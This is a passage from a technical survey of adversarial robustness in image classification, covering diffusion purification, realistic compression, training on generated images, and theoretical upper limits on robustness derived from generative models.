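Liu and Wei found that purification brings neighbouring images much closer together when the random draws are fixed. They randomly perturbed a clean image to produce a neighbourhood with a radius of 1.004. Purifying every image in it with the same draws reduced the radius to 0.241, while using different draws for each image increased it to 3.282. The choice of draws contributed about 170 times as much variance as the differences between the inputs. Purification with any one set of draws therefore maps the neighbourhood to a small cluster, whose position depends strongly on the draws.

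For a purifier f with fixed draws, a clean image x and a perturbation δ, the compression rate is

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖.

Liu and Wei averaged the compression rate over random perturbations. At a rate of 0.231, a perturbation of 8/255 would shrink to about 1.8/255. To predict robust accuracy, they measured how often the classifier withstands an attack of the reduced size around a purified clean image. The predictions were 26.0% for DDPM (23.7% measured), 40.9% without the initial noise (34.9% measured) and 10.6% for DDIM (10.9% measured). The first two are too high, perhaps because an attacker can choose directions that purification compresses less than average.

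Their explanation starts from Gaussian data. If each denoising step moves an image by a small amount h times the score, a displacement along a direction in which the data have variance s² shrinks by a factor of

1 − h/s².

If h = 0.001 and the variance is 1 along the manifold and 0.01 perpendicular to it, then after 20 steps 98% of an on-manifold displacement remains, but only 12% of an off-manifold one. In a diffusion model, most of the compression happens during denoising, because the score pulls nearby images together. Adding the initial noise only shifts the images and slightly reduces their contrast.

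Liu and Wei followed random perturbations through the diffusion model to check this. The perturbations shrank quickly at first, at about the off-manifold rate, and then more slowly, as one would expect if mainly on-manifold differences remained. But the paper defines the on-manifold directions of a diffusion model as those in which its score changes slowly, which are also the directions it compresses least. The claim that on-manifold differences survive is therefore partly true by definition. It also concerns the learned distribution, so it does not show that the surviving differences are natural.

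The measured compression is also consistent with more than one account of projection. Projecting a random perturbation from an n-dimensional input space onto a flat d-dimensional surface keeps about √(d/n) of its length, so a perfect projection onto 20 dimensions would keep only 8%, well below the measured 23.1%. Either DiffPure removes off-manifold differences incompletely, or it preserves many more than 20 directions. If it removed the off-manifold part completely and kept everything else, it would have to preserve about 164 directions to match the measurement.

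Even a perfect projection onto the natural-image distribution would keep perturbations that use non-robust features, because those features are part of natural variation. A successful attack on a purifier therefore does not prove that its generative model is wrong. Finding out whether it is wrong requires measuring how much of each adversarial perturbation survives purification and checking whether natural images vary in the same way.

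### Realistic reconstructions

Image compression lets researchers study purification with less computation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) passed ImageNet photographs through a learned compression model, CRDR, before classification. CRDR has an adjustable realism setting, which controls how closely the reconstructions, as a set, match natural images. A realistic reconstruction can replace leaves lost in compression with plausible invented ones. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

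| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Even without an attack, the classifier is more accurate on realistic reconstructions, which explains part of the gap. Realism still helps after allowing for this. Under the longest attack, accuracy is 31% of its clean value with high realism and 17% with low realism. But longer attacks nearly halved accuracy with high realism, so a test with only ten steps would have greatly overstated robustness.

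Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the advantage, because CRDR uses no random draws, both settings fail almost completely at 16/255, and the classifier's loss varies about equally irregularly around an image in both. Another compression model, Hyperprior, does mask its gradient. It kept nearly all its accuracy under a 400-step attack, but replacing its gradient with random numbers made no difference, so the gradient had been useless to the attack. An attack that used a second network to imitate Hyperprior's gradient reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

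Räber and colleagues suggest that realism helps by keeping reconstructions close to the natural-image distribution. They also point out that invented details can obscure the perturbation, and their experiment does not separate these effects. Their result does not contradict Liu and Wei's finding about FID. Räber and colleagues varied realism within one compression model, whereas Liu and Wei varied the sampler and the amount of noise, which also changed how strongly purification compressed differences.

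Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench classifiers that were already robust, and accuracy fell for every one. Either lost features or unfamiliar artefacts could explain the drop.

### Stronger noise and changes of class

Stronger noise can remove more of a perturbation, but it can also turn an image into a natural image of another class. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two clusters of data centred on 1 and −1. Denoising may move a noisy point from one cluster to the other. The result is typical of the data but has the wrong label, so moving an input to a region of high density does not guarantee a correct classification.

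NADD adds more noise than earlier methods, both before and during denoising. It also corrects the purified image to keep it within a ring-shaped region around the input. The outer limit is meant to preserve the content, and the inner limit is meant to stop the result from staying too close to an adversarial input. On ImageNet, NADD reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, about two percentage points above the previous best. It takes about one second per image, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's method.

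This record should be read with the same caution as DiffPure's original figure, because AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD+EOT in Lee and Kim's tests. NADD's extra noise may also make the purified image harder for an attacker to predict. Only tests in which the attacker knows the random draws can separate that effect from better removal of perturbations.

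## Using samples to train classifiers and to estimate the limits of robustness

A purifier has to run a generative model on every input. Researchers can also use the model beforehand, either to generate extra training images for a classifier or to calculate how robust any classifier could be. They can check whether training on generated images worked by testing the classifier on real photographs, but they can't check a calculated limit this way. Its accuracy for natural images therefore depends on how close the generator's distribution is to the natural one.

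### Why samples help

Adversarial training on a small dataset overfits badly. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 400 epochs (passes through the data). Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 54.37% around epoch 91 and fell to 45.29% by the end. By then, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 percentage points higher on training images than on test images.

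A generator trained on the same 50,000 images can still add useful training data, provided it has not just memorised them. Its architecture and training lead it to produce plausible new images that fill the gaps between the originals. The classifier must then give the right label around each new image too, so it can no longer succeed by fitting a separate small region around every photograph.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, checked whether generated images complement the training set. For each generated image, they used a pretrained network's features to find the most similar image among the training images, test images and other generated images. Ideally, each group would supply a third of the matches. For DDPM, an early diffusion model, 29% of the matches were training images, 29% were test images and 42% were other generated images.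 For mixup, which blends pairs of training images, 90% were training images and only 4% were test images. This may explain why mixup does little for robustness.

The extra images needn't be realistic. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images in each class and drew extremely blurry samples from it. Mixing one such sample with every four real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points.

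They also proved that a classifier of unlimited capacity can do as well when trained on generated images as on real ones under three conditions. The labels must be right for all realistic images, no sample may be an adversarial example for the classifier that supplies the labels, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing. The generator doesn't have to match how often each kind of image occurs in the real distribution. These frequencies do matter for a real network, because it wastes capacity on unrealistic images. In one test, a GAN served as the true distribution and supplied only 1% of the training images, while blurry Gaussian samples made up the rest. The largest network was 17.37 percentage points more robust than the smallest.

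### How far robustness can change between distributions

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, bounded how much a classifier's robustness can differ between generated and real images. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a labelled distribution D as

Rob(h, D) = E[ min d(x, x′) ], with the minimum over all x′ such that h(x′) ≠ y,

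where y is the label of x and d is a distance such as the Euclidean norm. This is the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h does not label y. If D is the real distribution, D̃ is the generated one and the classes are equally frequent in both, then for every classifier

|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ cwd(D, D̃).

To compute the conditional Wasserstein distance (cwd), one pairs the real images of each class with generated images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, then averages that distance over the classes.

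The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a generated image is 0.5 from the nearest error and 0.3 from its paired real image, the real image is at most 0.8 from that error. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound in one direction, and swapping the two distributions gives it in the other. Sehwag and colleagues also proved that no smaller bound holds for every pair of distributions.

The bound concerns average distances, so it doesn't limit the gap in robust accuracy between generated and real images at a fixed perturbation limit. Suppose every generated image is 1.75 from its nearest error, just beyond a limit of 1.74. If every real image is 0.02 closer, average robustness differs by only 0.02, but robust accuracy is 100% on the generated images and zero on the real ones.

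The distance between the two distributions is also hard to calculate. In the same paper, the average distance in pixel space from a generated image to the nearest CIFAR-10 photograph was 9 to 10, so no pairing of the two finite sets could have a smaller average distance. If these are Euclidean distances with pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, they are more than five times the length of the largest permitted perturbation. The distance between the distributions may be much smaller, since even new photographs would probably be far from the existing ones.

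### Ranking generators

Sehwag and colleagues therefore measure closeness with a discriminator like the one in a GAN. An ordinary discriminator is too sensitive for this, since one identified DDPM images with 98.3% accuracy and those of six GANs with at least 99.6%. The researchers instead let an attacker perturb every image by up to ε and train the discriminator to withstand this. If R(ε) is the best accuracy any discriminator can achieve against the attacker, their measure is

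ARC = ∫ (R(ε) − ½) dε, from ε = 0 to ∞.

Suppose each distribution consists of a single image and the two images are s apart. A discriminator can tell them apart perfectly until ε reaches s/2, when the attacker can move both images to their midpoint. ARC is then ½ × s/2 = s/4, so the distance equals 4 × ARC. In general, cwd is at least 4 × ARC.

To test the measure, they trained a classifier on a million images from each generator and no real images, then measured its robust accuracy on real test images. The same network trained on the 50,000 real training images reached 48.7% robust accuracy.

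| Generator | Robust accuracy on photographs | FID | ARC | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 | Separate classifier |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 | Generator |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 | Separate classifier |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 | Separate classifier |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 | Generator |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 | Generator |
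| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 | Generator |

ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, while FID puts StyleGAN first and WGAN-ALP last. However, the generators also differ in where their labels come from. Among those with the same source of labels, FID misorders only one pair in each group, so inaccurate labels may explain part of its apparent failure. They can't explain all of it, because Gowal and colleagues, whose method labels generated images with a separate classifier, also found that DDPM improved robustness more than StyleGAN2 did (60.73% against 58.17%), although StyleGAN2 had the better FID.

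A discriminator can also help select individual images. Sehwag and colleagues divided six million DDPM images into ten groups using the robust discriminator's scores for how real they looked. Robust accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the best and worst groups. But choosing the best 10 million of 15 million images improved robust accuracy by only 0.5 points on average over a random choice.

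### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data was 57.14% when Gowal and colleagues began. With 100 million DDPM images, they reached 66.10%. Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and reached 70.69% with 50 million images. They also varied the number of generated images for a smaller network while keeping the length of training fixed:

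| Generated images | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Half a million images were enough to stop the overfitting. Gains beyond 10 million were small partly because training was fixed at 400 epochs, which used only about 14 million generated images. With 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, the same network reached 67.31%.

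Image quality matters most when it is poor. One diffusion model, run for different numbers of steps, produced sets of a million images that varied in quality. Training with samples at an FID of 35.54 gave 57.78% robust accuracy, which was still better than using no samples. Samples at an FID of 2.48 gave 62.81%, and those at 1.82 gave 63.35%. FID can therefore track usefulness within one generator, even though it ranks different generators unreliably.

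Bartoldson and colleagues combined these effects in a scaling law for the training objective's loss on attacked test images. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images at each of several quality levels. If N is the number of weights and M the number of images, one version of the law is

loss = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / M^β + E(1 + FID)^ε,

where the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces the third. Poor samples therefore impose a minimum loss however many of them one generates. For the generator PFGM++, with an FID of 1.76, the estimated minimum was 0.56, compared with 0.48 for a hypothetical FID of zero.

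The scaling law was used to choose the settings for the model that leads RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy. That model was trained on one real photograph for every seven generated images. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, still above the previous record of 71.07%. Matching human performance by scale alone would take an estimated 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

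Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model's internal features as well as its samples. During adversarial training, they reward the classifier for having features that a small extra network can convert into the diffusion model's features for the same image. With 50 million generated images, this raised the robust accuracy of a vision transformer from 71.31%, a 2025 result, to 72.03%, which is still below the 2024 record of Bartoldson and colleagues.

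Generated images have brought larger gains in robust accuracy on ImageNet since 2021, when Gowal and colleagues used DDPM images to raise it only from 44.44% to 45.30%. Huang and colleagues raised it from 49.40% to 54.34% with four million generated images, and to 56.42% by also using diffusion features. Their classifier started from DINOv3, a network pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs, so these figures do not measure what could be achieved with the ImageNet training set alone.

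Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. Generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and they may help partly by simplifying the task. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with them needed 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its accuracy, compared with 14 for one trained without them. If generated images do simplify the task, a gain in robustness is not evidence that the generator reproduces the natural distribution.

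### Upper limits from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit on robustness from the generator alone. Their generator g turns a code z of k independent standard Gaussian values into an image. In the simplest version, it satisfies

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖,

so moving a code by 1 changes the image by at most L.

Any classifier divides the codes into regions, one for each label. If a region has probability μ, the codes within a distance r of it have a total probability of at least

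Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Gaussian counterpart of the argument about caps on high-dimensional spheres, and the lowest value occurs when the region's boundary is flat. With two equally common labels, at least 68% of codes are therefore within 1 of a code with the other label, and 95% are within 2. With ten equally common labels, the figures are 89% and 99.5%. The corresponding images are at most L and 2L apart.

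Whether a perturbation of length 2L is small depends on the norm of the images. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images to have the same average norm as the codes, about √k. If L is 1 after rescaling, a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of a typical image's norm for k = 100, but only 2% for k = 10,000. A smooth generator with high-dimensional codes therefore implies that every classifier is easy to fool.

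These perturbations stay on the learned surface. Perturbations that leave it can make an attack easier, but a defender can limit the loss of robustness by giving each input the label of the nearest image on the surface. Suppose an image on the surface is at least r from any image there with a different label. After a perturbation shorter than r/2, the nearest image on the surface is less than r/2 from the perturbed input, so it is less than r from the original and has the same label. A defender who can always find the nearest image therefore retains at least half of the robustness to perturbations that stay on the surface.

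The limit applies to people too, because every change of label counts, even a correct one. If a smooth generator produces both cats and dogs, it must also produce images in between, and anyone labeling them must switch from "cat" to "dog" somewhere. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with long codes can describe natural images. A low limit may therefore be due to a flaw in the generator.

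People are not completely robust at the usual CIFAR-10 limit. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded 727 attacked images that no longer clearly showed the original class, their best model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 judged the images, so the count is a rough estimate.

### Intrinsic robustness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoid the images between classes by using a separate generator for each class. They estimate intrinsic robustness, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with at least a given error rate could achieve. If each class has error rate α and the perturbation limit is ε, robust accuracy is at most

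1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L) + δ,

where L needs to hold only near each code, and δ is the share of codes for which it may fail. With δ = 0, the formula gives these limits:

| ε/L | Error rate 5% | Error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 97% |
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |

Only errors count here, so a classifier that makes none faces no limit. The result also depends heavily on L. Nobody can check every direction around every code, and a search that misses the steepest one underestimates L and makes the limit too strict.

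Zhang and colleagues estimated the limits of robustness for GANs trained on MNIST and ImageNet. They also trained robust classifiers on images from these generators, so that the limits and the classifiers applied to the same distribution. The classifiers fell far short of the limits. Better training might close this gap, but the limits may also be too high, because the proof assumes the most favourable possible arrangement of errors, which real networks may be unable to achieve.

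Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated intrinsic robustness without a generator. They searched the dataset for a region that contains a share α of the images and has as few others as possible within ε of it. If a region with 1% of the images has another 9% within ε, a classifier that misclassified everything in that region and nothing else would have a robust accuracy of 90%. Gilmer and colleagues used the same idea to construct their MNIST region.

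Searching the data for a region gives a lower bound on achievable robustness, apart from sampling error, while the generator gives an upper bound for any classifier on the generated images. The search can consider only fairly simple regions, because a very flexible one could weave between the sampled images and seem far from the rest. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that their estimate converges to the true value, but Zhang and colleagues object that nobody knows how close it is for a finite dataset.

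Later papers search over different sets of regions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses regions with flat boundaries, the best shape for Gaussian data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) requires the region to contain images whose labels are sufficiently uncertain. This requirement excludes some regions, so it can lower the estimated limit but not raise it.

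### From the generator to natural images

The limits of Fawzi and colleagues carry over to natural images, again by the triangle inequality, if the generated and real distributions are close in Wasserstein distance. With two equally common labels, generated images are on average at most 0.80L from a change of label. If real and generated images can be paired with an average distance of D between them, the average for real images is at most 0.80L + D. For L = 1 and D = 0.1, this bound is 0.9, which is still informative. For L = 1 and D = 9, it is 9.8, which is useless for perturbations of length 1.74.

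A low FID does not show that D is small, because FID measures distance between a network's features rather than between pixels. A generator that reproduced every training image equally often would have an FID of zero against the training set, although new photographs may be far from all of them. Conversely, adversarial perturbations could change the features, and therefore FID, a great deal while barely changing any image's pixels. The predicted 90% ceiling on robust accuracy has the same weakness, since it assumes that a generator with an FID of zero would be as good as unlimited real data.

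ARC can show that the distributions are too far apart but not that they are close, because 4 × ARC is only a lower bound on the conditional distance. It also does not use labels, so if a generator swapped the labels of all its cats and dogs, ARC would not change, but robustness measured on its images could be completely misleading.

Better evidence would come from an encoder e that turns held-out photographs into codes. If those codes followed the generator's Gaussian distribution exactly, each photograph and its reconstruction would form a valid pair, so the average reconstruction error would be an upper bound on D. If they don't, one adds L times the Wasserstein distance W between the two distributions of codes:

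D ≤ E‖x − g(e(x))‖ + L · W.

Estimating W for short codes takes far less data than estimating D for images. If the average reconstruction error were 0.2, L were 1 and W were 0.1, D would be at most 0.3. But the autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had an average error of 7.88, which is far too large to give a useful limit on D.

Researchers can also test the whole procedure on a known distribution. Sehwag and colleagues tested their bound on ten Gaussian classes in 128 dimensions, where the distance can be calculated from a formula. The measured changes in robustness stayed below the bound. To test a limit on robustness, researchers could train a second generator on samples from a first and check whether both give the same limit. With photographs, a classifier that exceeded the calculated limit would show that the limit does not hold for them, but current classifiers are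 too far below the limits of Zhang and colleagues for this test to be very informative.
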